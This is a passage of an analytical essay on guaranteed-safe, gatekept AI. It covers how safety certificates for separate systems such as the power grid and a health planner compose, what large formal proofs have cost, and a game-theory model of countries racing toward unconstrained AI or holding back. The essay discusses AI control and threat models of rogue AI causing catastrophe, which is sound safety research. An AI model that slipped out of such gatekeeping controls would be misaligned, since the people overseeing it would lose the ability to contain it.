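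Ammann later gave some examples. One is to rewrite important software with proofs that it lacks the bugs attackers exploit. Another is to prove that a given virus cannot infect people, by checking that no pairing of a protein it codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells could let it into a cell. The check would be cautious, so it would also flag some useful gene therapies. Scientists would prepare antibodies against the dangerous fragments it found, and DNA suppliers would refuse to make any fragment that no antibody could neutralise.

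She accepts that the whole scheme is too hard for current technology. The scheme also needs a world model of cell biology, which work on balancing an electricity grid would not produce.

### Adopting gatekept AI and giving up the rest

Dalrymple's chain conflates two kinds of spread. Voluntary adoption happens when a buyer finds that gatekept AI is the best tool for a job. An exclusive commitment happens when governments and companies promise to use powerful AI only when it is gatekept, even for jobs where unconstrained AI would serve them better. His argument that safe AI must be an acceptable substitute for less safe AI fits adoption well, since a grid operator chooses one controller over another. But a grid controller can't replace an AI that designs weapons or writes software, so a country will use both unless something stops it.

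If the pilot succeeded and cut Britain's balancing bill by a tenth, NESO would want to keep the system, grid operators abroad would ask for their own, and a water company might wonder whether the method could run its pumps. This would support the case for voluntary adoption, but none of these organisations would have given anything up. A rule against uncertified AI changes behaviour only where people would otherwise choose uncertified AI, and a successful pilot is by design a case where they wouldn't. Finding out whether the leading powers would accept such a rule would require looking at jobs where the gatekept version is slower, more expensive or unavailable.

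The two kinds of spread also differ in how much partial adoption helps. Ten countries that adopt gatekept grid controllers benefit even if no others do. But if ten countries commit to gatekept AI and an eleventh with equal computing power doesn't, a rogue AI from the eleventh can harm them all.

A pilot could still help the commitment indirectly. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a supporter's post from 2024, describes the plan as a way to shift incentives away from a race to the bottom by showing a credible safe path. This is plausible, because governments have little to negotiate about if they believe the only alternative to racing is to do without powerful AI. If so, a working example is close to a precondition for agreement, but it remains unclear whether anyone would accept the sacrifices involved. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the thesis's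 forerunner, had already doubted that this was politically feasible, even if the technical parts worked.

Dalrymple has since come to a similar view. He told The Cognitive Revolution that in all his work from 2022 to 2025 he had assumed that researchers would first develop a safe method, and that international coordination would then make every player with a dangerous amount of computing power follow it or an equivalent. He still thinks the method is technically feasible, but he now doubts the coordination, which he says would be easy if everyone believed that the chance of catastrophe was 50 per cent or more. He thinks the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. A grid pilot would not raise it, and might lower it further by making powerful AI look manageable.

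Ammann's 2026 thesis relies on voluntary adoption alone. She expects the programme to work through the verified systems that ARIA pays for, other people building on the open tools, and a change in what experts believe is achievable. None of this requires a government to promise to give up unconstrained AI.

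## Can guarantees for separate domains be joined?

Even if Britain's grid, railways, hospitals and ports each ran on AI with its own certificate, the certificates together would not amount to a guarantee for the whole country. Each proof depends on assumptions about the world around its system, including the other systems.

A lockdown shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a health authority uses a gatekept planner certified to keep hospital admissions below a limit, and the grid uses a gatekept controller whose world model describes demand in ordinary years. On a sunny spring day, the planner closes shops and factories at a few hours' notice. Demand falls far below anything in the controller's model while solar output stays high, and the controller runs out of plants it can turn down. The planner has met its specification, and the controller's certificate is still valid because it doesn't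 cover days like this.

With Dalrymple's common modelling language, engineers could at least feed an epidemic model's estimate of how much a lockdown would change electricity demand into a grid model. They could go further and build one world model that covers both. But then the people auditing the grid would also have to audit epidemiology, and once the model included transport, fuel and food, nobody could read it. The alternative is to keep the proofs separate and check only the points where the systems interact.

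### How two proofs fit together

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work that ARIA helped to fund, credit the method to Amir Pnueli, who published it in 1985. Each system has an assumption about what it will receive from outside, and a guarantee about what it will send out as long as that assumption holds. For the planner and the grid, with invented numbers, the reasoning runs like this:

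1. The planner's proof assumes that hospitals report admissions to within 5 per cent. It guarantees that no order will shift national demand by more than 2 gigawatts in a day.
2. The grid's proof assumes that health orders will shift demand by no more than 3 gigawatts in a day. It guarantees that frequency and line flows will stay within their limits.
3. Someone checks the link. Every shift that the planner's guarantee permits must satisfy the grid's assumption, and it does, because 2 is less than 3.
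4. The pair is therefore safe as long as hospitals report correctly. The grid no longer has to assume anything about health orders, since the planner's guarantee covers them.

Capucci and Myers write each system's own proof as two conditions. For a system in state *s* that receives input *i*:

*s* is safe and *i* meets the assumption ⇒ the next state is safe

*s* is safe ⇒ the output meets the guarantee

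If the grid could cope with only 1 gigawatt, the check in step 3 would fail even though both certificates remained valid. The grid could then hold more reserve, or the health authority could phase in its orders more slowly, but the mathematics doesn't determine which of them should adjust.

Two systems often affect each other. The health authority's laboratories need electricity, so the planner's proof may assume that the grid works, while the grid's proof assumes that the planner limits its demand. Such apparently circular reasoning can be sound. In the machines that Capucci and Myers describe, the output depends only on the present state. If both systems start in safe states, both outputs meet their guarantees, so each system receives a permitted input and moves to another safe state, where the same argument applies. The argument would fail if each system could react to the other within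 the same instant.

Engineers already use the method on single vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a tool called AGREE, which checked contracts of this kind on a model of the software in DARPA's quadcopter. A quadcopter's designers can list every connection between its parts because they put them there, but no designer can supply such a list for an epidemic and a power grid, because nobody designed the connection between them.

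A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who works on the approach, considers getting guarantees for each module and each "pipe" between modules to be straightforward engineering. That is plausible when the pipe is a cable carrying messages in a known format. It is less plausible for the link between health policy and electricity demand, which depends on millions of people deciding whether to stay at home.

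### Why stable systems can be unstable together

Many guarantees for physical systems concern stability, meaning that the system settles down after a disturbance. The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from rest, much as height measures how far a marble is from the bottom of a bowl. For a system with outside influences, the condition that Capucci and Myers use amounts to:

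rate of change of distance ≤ push from outside − pull back towards rest

The pull has to grow with the distance, so that a limited push moves the system only a limited way and the system settles again once the push stops.

Two systems can each pass this test and still be unstable when connected. A standard textbook pair shows why:

x′ = −x + c·y

y′ = −y + c·x

If y stays at zero, x dies away, and vice versa. With a weak link, c = 0.5, the connected pair also settles, though more slowly. If nothing changes except that the link is strengthened to c = 2, each system's disturbance comes back to it amplified, and x and y both grow without limit.

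Capucci and Myers track how much of the pull a link uses up. The joined proof works only if some pull is left over, which they call "enough slack". In the example, a link of 0.5 uses half of each system's pull, while a link of 2 would need twice as much as there is. The amounts add up when engineers connect groups of systems that are already connected, so each further layer of wiring leaves less slack. For two systems in a chain, where only the first affects the second, Capucci and Myers work out what the link requires, building on an earlier result by the control theorist Eduardo Sontag. Engineers can therefore test whether two certificates join, but the certificates may fail the test.

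Another rule in the paper would help with auditing. If a simplified model has a certificate, and the detailed system always behaves as that model allows, the guarantee also holds for the detailed system. The grid's auditors might then be able to read a short description of the health planner while others audit the planner itself.

This does not yet provide what ARIA's programme needs. Capucci and Myers set out the algebra and leave practical software to later work. Their safety conditions either hold or fail, whereas the programme's sample specification limits a probability. Their framework can include random systems, but its basic way of running two side by side treats their random events as independent. A storm that brings down power lines and fills hospitals would therefore have to be modelled as something both systems share. Capucci and Myers list probabilistic systems and more general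 requirements over time among their next steps.

### The larger theory

In July 2026, Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that a fuller account, several hundred pages long, was due in September. It would contain the mathematics for world models that span many scales and combine different kinds of modelling. A user could ask for a proof that, say, the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent, but the model would not simulate the future. A very capable AI would build the proof by assume-guarantee reasoning from one scale to the next, or by keeping track of energy, since limited energy restricts what a physical system can do. Dalrymple expects these proofs to be far too complex for people to follow. He thinks the scientific community could just about understand the underlying assumptions if many thousands of scientists helped audit them.

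Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, had asked how a growing number of small proofs could add up to safety for all of society. Dalrymple's immediate answer was to avoid having to join most of them. One could verify that an automated factory makes only protective masks, or only machines for making masks, and then distribute the masks everywhere. This is a sensible way to get a large benefit from a small proof. The factory's certificate is obtainable because it depends on so little of the surrounding economy, which is also why it guarantees very little about that economy.

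Ammann's 2026 thesis lists a "library of composability results" among the things the tooling strand still aims to deliver. She also wants a shared database that accepts a change only with a proof, and that identifies the broken constraint when two teams' changes conflict. Suppose the health authority raised its planner's limit from 2 to 4 gigawatts. The database could immediately flag the conflict with the grid's limit of 3, but only if somebody had recorded that the grid depends on health orders.

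### A thousand small risks

Even if every link passes its check, the permitted risks accumulate. ARIA's sample specification allowed a system a chance of just under one in ten thousand of adding harm to anyone. If 1,000 systems each used the whole allowance, the chance of at least one violation would be at most

1,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹, or 10 per cent

This bound holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the exact figure is about 9.5 per cent. If they all have a single cause, the figure could be as low as 0.01 per cent, but then all thousand systems would fail together. With 10,000 systems the bound reaches 100 per cent and is useless.

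Keeping the total at 10⁻⁴ would require each of the thousand systems to meet a limit of 10⁻⁷. A proof to that standard would still depend on its world model. If careful auditors missed a serious error in one model out of a hundred, about ten of the thousand systems would have faulty models, and the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. Tightening the certificates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ would then do little to reduce the overall risk.

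The sum is also valid only if someone has checked the links between systems. Any chain of failures must then start with one system that broke its guarantee while everything around it was still behaving as guaranteed. Adding up the allowances covers every such starting point, provided each allowance includes broken guarantees to other systems as well as harm to people. Without the checks, the 10 per cent leaves out the lockdown case, since neither system there broke a guarantee. The number of links could be large, since a thousand systems form almost half a million pairs. Even if each system affected only ten others, there would be 10,000 links to find and check.

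Whether 10 per cent is too much depends on the harm. A 10 per cent chance that anyone gets hurt across a thousand industrial systems would be a huge improvement on ordinary industry, but the same chance of a disaster that kills millions would be intolerable. A regulator could therefore set stricter limits on the systems that could do the most harm. If only ten of the systems could cause a national disaster, limiting each to a 10⁻⁵ chance of doing so would keep the total chance of such a disaster to at most 10⁻⁴, and the other 990 could have looser limits on lesser harms.

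### What large proofs have cost

The best-known large proof concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the core part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. According to Fisher and colleagues, designing and writing it took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11. The team also spent nine person-years on proof tools and research. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof has about 480,000. Other projects in their survey were smaller or easier:

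| System | Size | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (microkernel) | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years |
| CompCert (compiler for the C language) | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 person-years |
| FSCQ (file system) | 24,000 lines of code and proof | Under 5 person-years |
| certiKOS (hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine) | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year |
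| RockSalt (browser security checker) | 100 lines of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 person-years |

Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work than CompCert, which is also of production quality. A compiler's job is easy to state, since the translated program has to do what the original did, while a correct kernel takes pages to describe. CompCert also works in more than ten separate stages, so its developers could prove each stage on its own, but the parts of a microkernel depend on one another too closely for that. If the same pattern holds for larger systems, proofs will be easiest where the parts of an economy have few connections, and hardest for systems like the power grid, on which almost everything else depends.

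At seL4's rate, proving 10 million lines of code would take 11,000 person-years, even if the effort rose only in proportion to size. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Weaker guarantees take much less work. Facebook's INFER tool can check a code change in under ten minutes, but it looks only for particular faults, such as attempts to use data that isn't there.

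HACMS, the DARPA programme, reduced the work of verification by not proving everything. In its first phase the team rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines in all, and proved a few security properties, such as that the craft ignores any command without valid credentials. Professional hackers then had six weeks with the source code and failed to break in. In the second phase the team ran seL4 on the quadcopter and put an unverified camera program in a sealed-off compartment. The hackers started with full control of that compartment. During a flight they wrecked the camera program, but they couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flying. Boeing used a similar design on a helicopter large enough to carry pilots.

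The team joined these systems in a different way, by proving that nothing the camera program did could affect the flight controls. They therefore didn't need to check that the program behaved well, and one verified kernel replaced many separate checks. Physical infrastructure has partial equivalents, such as circuit breakers, fuel stocks and spare capacity, which stop problems in one place from spreading. But a lockdown would still change how much electricity people use, which no kernel can prevent.

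CompCert also shows how errors can enter where a proof's coverage ends. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that had not yet been verified and in the compiler's description of the hardware. The verified middle of the compiler produced no wrong code in about six years of computing time.

AI has made proofs easier to find. Ammann noted in 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and AI provers have since scored much higher. The effect on the effort needed to verify a whole system is harder to establish. The 2026 thesis states that this effort has historically "scaled poorly with system size" and that AI "stands to change" this, but it gives no figure for any reduction so far. It also warns that AI's ability to write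 software has outpaced people's ability to verify it. As AI takes over the search for proofs, more of the remaining work lies in writing and auditing specifications and assumptions, including the assumptions that make up the links between domains.

### Where Dickson and Ammann disagree

Andrew Dickson, the critic whom Ammann quotes most, argues that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most. He says a proof is about symbols, and when applied to the world it covers only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations". He adds that a useful model would need detailed data about the world's initial state, which is rarely available.

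Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model used only to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and it can allow for a range of starting conditions. Her example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This approximation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, although, as she says, nobody had proved a limit on the error.

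She is right that exactness isn't necessary, and this mostly answers the point about starting data. But no proof can settle whether the real temperature will stay below 50 degrees, because that is a question about the world. Caution also compounds when systems are linked. If each system in a chain has to allow for 20 per cent more variation than the one before it, the tenth must cope with about five times the original range, and a guarantee that broad may be worthless. One commenter on her post calls it "risible" to claim that models of this kind can be both cautious and informative. That goes too far for something like a power grid, where engineers already work with safety margins, but it is a reasonable worry about long chains of systems.

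Dickson's argument is stronger on the difference between software and physical systems. He says engineers proved that the software on NASA's Perseverance lander matched its design, but proved nothing about the landing. Ammann accepts that the systems verified so far are simpler than the ones she has in mind and took a great deal of labour, but she is counting on AI to make the harder proofs feasible. HACMS fits Dickson's description, because its proofs were about software and assumed that the hardware worked and that attackers couldn't touch the vehicle. His objection holds until someone produces a comparable result for a physical process.

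Dickson also accuses advocates of promising failure rates of zero. Ammann's convincing answer to this charge is that a proof can establish, relative to a model, that a probability is below 1 per cent, which is neither certainty nor a rough estimate. ARIA's own sample specification takes this form.

He also objects that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann responds that short periods can be enough if a backup controller is always ready to take over. That works for one system, but with several, a shared shock such as a storm could push the grid, the railways and the hospitals onto their backups at the same moment, and each backup's proof might assume that the other systems were running normally. The link checks would therefore have to cover the backups as well.

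Dickson and Ammann also disagree about whether AI will help in time. Dickson expects it to help with proving, but thinks modelling and specification are harder. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and search for gaps, with people auditing the results. Dickson seems right about the bottleneck, since trust also ends up depending on specifications and assumptions according to the 2026 thesis. His conclusion that help would come only with superintelligence, and so too late, is harder to defend. AI can already produce useful drafts for people to check, though the checking may turn out to be slow.

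The sharpest dispute is about biology. Dickson doesn't expect DNA synthesis machines that come with a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that judging DNA sequences by formal proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies with her scheme for checking how a virus's proteins interact with human cells, which she admits is beyond current technology. Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provable safety, makes a more modest proposal in a comment on her post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible because it leaves the biology to the board, but the machine's safety would then depend on the board's list being right.

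Ammann's cryptographic methods can only partly show a buyer that a certificate describes the machine being sold. They can identify the software, but they can't show that a sensor is in the right place or that a valve closes fully, so Dickson is right that physical systems would still need inspections.

Ammann names power, water, transport and supply chains among the systems the approach could secure. These all depend on one another, and she doesn't discuss in her reply how a guarantee for one would still hold if the others changed.

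## How much value did gatekept AI have to deliver for rivals to cooperate?

Even if engineers could combine separate certificates, countries would have to restrict themselves to gatekept AI for years while they built defences against rogue AI, and each would worry that a rival wasn't doing the same. Dalrymple's two limits were that this wait should last less than 15 years and that gatekept AI should deliver more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. He supported them with a small game-theory model in Appendix B of the 2024 thesis. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) repeats the model with the same example.

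### Two players, two strategies

The model has two players, which could be countries or companies. Each chooses once between "safe design" and "mainstream". A player that chooses safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period ends. That period lasts as long as a rogue or misused AI could cause a catastrophe that society cannot withstand. A mainstream player uses unconstrained AI from the start.

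One player then wins the race, and the winner's choice settles which kind of AI prevails. An accident may follow, and it ruins both players equally. Dalrymple scores an accident as 0 and winning with unconstrained AI, without an accident, as 1. The other inputs are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with unconstrained AI | 50% |
| Chance of an accident with safe design | 0.6% |
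| Chance that a safe player beats an unconstrained rival | 5% |
| Share of the value that the loser keeps if unconstrained AI wins | 10% |
| Share that the loser keeps if safe design wins | at least 99% |
| Annual discount rate | 5.33% |

If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Losing to a safe design does a player almost no harm, because Dalrymple defines safe design as a multilateral project.

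### What the wait costs

Restricting AI has a price, which the model expresses as α, the share of unconstrained AI's total value that a player still gets under safe design. Suppose unconstrained AI would produce value at a steady rate for ever. With a discount rate of 5.33 per cent, a pound's worth of value in *t* years is worth γᵗ pounds today, where γ = 1/1.0533. Under safe design, a player gets only a fraction α₀ of the value for the first T years and all of it afterwards. Therefore

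α = (∫₀ᵀ α₀γᵗ dt + ∫ᵀ^∞ γᵗ dt) / ∫₀^∞ γᵗ dt

The first T years account for a share 1 − γᵀ of all discounted value and the later years for γᵀ, so this simplifies to

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Dalrymple's worked example represents what he hoped would be true after a successful programme: a wait of T = 10 years, with gatekept AI yielding α₀ = 16.9 per cent of unconstrained AI's value. The first ten years hold about 40.5 per cent of the discounted value, so

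α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

About nine-tenths of that 0.66 comes from the years after the restrictions end.

Here α₀ measures coverage by AI's economic value, not by share of GDP. It combines how much activity uses gatekept AI with how well that AI performs, so gatekeepers could reach 16.9 per cent by matching unconstrained AI in a few high-value fields or by delivering mediocre performance in many.

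### Four payoffs and a stag hunt

The expected payoffs follow from the inputs, with 0.663 as the more exact value of α and 0.657 as the loser's 99 per cent of it:

- Both choose safe design: 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) ≈ 0.66
- You choose safe design and your rival races: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08
- You race and your rival chooses safe design: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51
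- Both race: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.28

| Your payoff | Rival chooses safe design | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You choose safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If your rival chooses safe design, you do best to choose it too, because 0.66 is more than 0.51, but if your rival races, you do best to race. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither player can do better by changing their own choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes the same way for competing nations and concludes that cooperation is strategically viable.

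With different payoffs, the rivals could face one of two worse games. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would prefer joint restraint to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. In a deadlock, both prefer a race to joint restraint. On the thesis's chart, Dalrymple placed perceptions at the time, a 30-year wait with 3 per cent of the value, in deadlock. He expected a successful programme to move them to 13 years and 6 per cent, just inside the stag hunt region.

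A stag hunt makes cooperation possible without making it safe. The thesis doesn't calculate how far each side would have to trust the other, but the payoffs imply an answer. If you think your rival will choose safe design with probability *x*, you should do the same when

0.66*x* + 0.08(1 − *x*) > 0.51*x* + 0.28(1 − *x*)

This requires *x* to be above about 57 per cent. If perceptions reached 13 years and 6 per cent, as Dalrymple expected, the threshold would be 87 per cent. So even if the programme had changed opinion as he hoped, two suspicious governments could still have raced.

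### Testing the two limits

The remaining calculations with Dalrymple's formulas are new and do not appear in the thesis. They all start from the condition that makes joint restraint stable: cooperating with a cooperative rival must pay more than racing against one. If *p* is the chance of an accident with unconstrained AI, the condition is

0.989α > 0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.049α

or, more simply,

α > 1.011(1 − *p*)

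For rivals to cooperate, safe design has to preserve a share of AI's value (α) slightly larger than the chance that unconstrained AI turns out well. If that chance is 50 per cent, which is Dalrymple's figure, α must exceed 0.505.

If the wait T is below 13.1 years, γᵀ alone is above 0.505, so α₀ could be zero. Both players could switch off their superhuman AI for 13 years and still have no reason to break the agreement. With a 14-year wait, gatekept AI would have to yield about 4 per cent of unconstrained AI's value, and with a 15-year wait about 9 per cent.

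Meeting both of Dalrymple's limits therefore doesn't quite guarantee that rivals avoid a prisoner's dilemma. A wait of just under 15 years with just over 5 per cent of the value satisfies both conditions, yet α is only 0.49 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid this with 5 per cent of the value, the wait can last at most 14.2 years. The discrepancy is small for a rough model, and Dalrymple presented the limits as conditions for a consensus rather than as an exact boundary.

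The accident probability matters far more:

| Chance of an accident with unconstrained AI | Longest wait if gatekept AI yields nothing | Share of value needed for a 5-year wait | For a 10-year wait | For a 15-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 26.5 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 13.1 years | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 30% | 6.7 years | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| 15% | 2.9 years | 38% | 65% | 74% |
| 5% | 0.8 years | 83% | 90% | 93% |

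If both sides believe that unconstrained AI has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the plan needs only a short wait, and gatekept AI needs to cover very little of the economy. If they put the chance at 5 per cent, a ten-year agreement requires gatekept AI to deliver 90 per cent of the value that unconstrained AI would. Gatekeepers could hardly reach that if they left out chatbots, media and advertising, as Dalrymple and Ammann expected. If the two sides put the chance below about 1.1 per cent, gatekept AI cannot deliver enough value to make them cooperate, because α, the share of unconstrained AI's value that it delivers, cannot exceed 1.

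Under Dalrymple's own assumptions, a grid pilot targeted α₀, the quantity that mattered least. The pilot could show that gatekept AI makes money, which would raise α₀, but α₀ was already high enough with a 50 per cent accident risk and a ten-year wait. The length of the wait mattered more, and a pilot would provide little evidence about that.

Extra value still reduces the trust that cooperation requires. With a ten-year wait and a 50 per cent accident risk, each player must be 70 per cent sure of the other if gatekept AI yields nothing, 57 per cent sure if it yields 16.9 per cent of the value, and 50 per cent sure if it yields 28 per cent. Raising the loser's share after an unconstrained victory from 10 to 50 per cent also lowers the confidence needed, to 41 per cent in Dalrymple's example, but has no effect on whether joint restraint is stable.

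### How much the future counts

Dalrymple took his discount rate from the US federal funds rate at the time, to reflect how large investors weigh present money against future money. At 10 per cent a year instead, the longest wait without any value from gatekept AI falls from 13 years to 7. At 1 per cent, which Dalrymple used in another chart as a rate for the distant future, it rises to about 69 years. In his ten-year example, the stag hunt begins at an accident risk of 34 per cent with the higher of his two rates and 9 per cent with the lower. A government that plans for future generations could therefore accept an agreement that a company under investor pressure would reject.

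The formula also assumes that AI would produce the same value every year. If its value instead grew by 3 per cent a year, more of the total would come after the restrictions ended, and the 13-year limit would become about 30 years. In the model, a restricted player gets the full value of unconstrained AI as soon as the wait is over. If the restrictions had slowed research, the player would have to catch up first, which would have the opposite effect by lowering α.

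### Where the 50 per cent came from

The accident probability affects the result most, but Dalrymple didn't estimate it from evidence. He used 50 per cent, which he called "minimally confident", and justified it in a footnote. One way to choose a probability when you know nothing is to minimise its greatest possible distance from the truth. With only two outcomes, this gives 50 per cent.

The argument would give 50 per cent for any yes-or-no question about which nothing was known. It would also give 50 per cent for safe design, where Dalrymple used 0.6 per cent. He had reasons to think safe design much less dangerous, though the appendix doesn't explain that figure. The exact figure matters little, because raising it to 10 per cent would shorten the longest wait without value only from 13.1 to 11.2 years.

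Surveys of researchers suggest a lower risk from unconstrained AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15 per cent chance that racing to superintelligence ends in catastrophe. It reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes this severe. These questions don't exactly match Dalrymple's "accident", but at 15 per cent his game still requires gatekept AI to provide about two-thirds of unconstrained AI's value during a ten-year wait.

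Each player's choice depends on its own beliefs about the risk, as Roussel and colleagues emphasise, and the two may not agree. If Washington put the risk at 50 per cent and Beijing at 5 per cent, or the reverse, the less worried government would determine how much value gatekept AI had to deliver. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that his own estimate of an AI catastrophe was now below 5 per cent. He added that some players would now rather race than have everyone slow down, which in his model is a deadlock.

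### Is life without AI as bad as a catastrophe?

Dalrymple's payoff scale implies that a world permanently without superhuman AI is no better than one that an AI has wrecked. If gatekept AI yielded nothing and the restrictions never ended, α would be zero, the same score as an accident.

This may suit a start-up, which would go bankrupt either way. It doesn't suit a country. Suppose a government regards life without superhuman AI as worth *u*, on the same scale from catastrophe at 0 to victory at 1. The value of safe design is then

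α + (1 − α)*u*

and this whole expression, rather than α, has to exceed 1.011(1 − *p*). At a 5 per cent accident risk and a ten-year wait, a government with *u* = 0.5 would need gatekept AI to deliver 80 per cent of unconstrained AI's value. With *u* = 0.9 it would need only 2 per cent. The demand for nearly complete coverage at low risk therefore applies to players who care mostly about AI's profits, and much less to those who are fairly content with the present.

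Roussel and colleagues use a related idea in their own model, where two states either race or pause. They let the cost of losing control exceed the benefit of winning, as it plausibly would if everyone died. As the perceived cost rises, the game changes from a race that neither state will leave, to a trust game like Dalrymple's, and then to a situation in which both prefer to pause.

Concern about relative power has the opposite effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two economies that each judge their position by their own capability minus some multiple of the rival's, and concludes that they will race and cut safety to a minimum. Dalrymple's players care only about their own payoffs. If each instead subtracted more than about 26 per cent of the other's payoff from its own, his stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a cooperative rival cuts the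 rival's payoff from 0.66 to 0.08. Great powers may well care about each other's strength that much.

### More than two players

Dalrymple's game has only two players, who are equally matched. Adding players makes trust harder. Suppose there are five, and if one races, the others end up as badly off as in the two-player game. Each player must then be 57 per cent sure that all four others will hold back, which means being about 87 per cent sure of each one if their decisions are independent.

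*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same concern as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for all. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries. Few could have built a dangerous system, but an agreement would have had to cover any that could.

More competitors can also make the race more dangerous, whereas Dalrymple's accident probability stays at 50 per cent however many players race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them own, but each considers only its own losses, and arriving early improves its chance of winning the market. With Gan's illustrative inputs, two racing laboratories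 face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, three face 75 per cent, and four or five face 81 per cent. With three laboratories, a common rule on research would reduce the chance from 75 to 6 per cent. If one laboratory slows down alone, the risk falls much less, because the others slow only part of the way.

The extra danger lowers the confidence that players in Dalrymple's game need in each other before they cooperate. If an accident were 75 per cent likely when both players raced, but still 50 per cent likely when only one did, the payoff from a mutual race would fall from 0.28 to 0.14. Each player would then need to be only 28 per cent sure that the other would choose safe design before choosing it too, because racing would offer so little protection against a rival who also raced.

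Real rivals are seldom equal either. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leading country that fears catastrophe may pause while the one behind it races in the hope of overtaking it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. That weakens a model in which both players have an even chance and decide once, before either is ahead.

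### Cheating and the chance to respond

Each player in Appendix B moves only once, so neither can promise restraint and then cheat, or punish the other for cheating. Adding both possibilities changes the answer, but their effects partly offset each other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when that risk is low, but when it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable and both can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In one example, a leader that briefly slows while its rival keeps racing gets a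 payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start.

Cooperation is easier when each company can respond to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh find that, if the risk is not too high, the two companies can hold back for ever whenever both prefer joint restraint to a joint race, because each knows that if it races, the other will too. Dalrymple's game has a stricter condition, because restraint must also be better than racing against a rival who holds back. If Fudenberg and Koh's condition applied to his numbers, a 50 per cent accident risk would allow a wait of nearly 25 years with no value from gatekept AI. At a 5 per cent risk, the wait could last about 12 years, so the 90 per cent requirement for a ten-year agreement would disappear.

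That comparison favours cooperation, because it assumes that a player who discovers cheating still has time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh also examine companies that keep new models hidden for a while before releasing them. A longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before anyone responds. At moderate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit, and at low levels it fails however short the delay is. Early detection could therefore have helped Dalrymple's agreement as much as a more profitable gatekeeper would.

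In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In his model, it leaves the incentive to race as strong as before.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. Dalrymple's game leaves out the people who download such a model. They don't choose between his two strategies or sign an agreement, and a government cannot recall their copies.

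In Gan's model, openness can even slow the race. If every laboratory immediately published each discovery about AI capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would settle at the pace a common rule would set. Gan calls this an ideal. Real releases come late and leave some research private. They also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. He also doesn't consider what outsiders might do with a powerful AI model that has no gatekeeper.

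Dalrymple's agreement depends partly on whether restraint increases the danger from outsiders. A risk that was the same whatever the two players did would shrink all four payoffs in proportion and leave their choices unchanged. But if the two leaders held back for ten years, open-weight developers might catch up and build the dangerous systems instead. If this raised the chance of a catastrophe under safe design from 0.6 to 30 per cent, the longest wait without value from gatekept AI would drop from 13 years to about six. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he would like the United States and China to agree to stop releasing their models openly and to offer access through systems that screen for dangerous uses.

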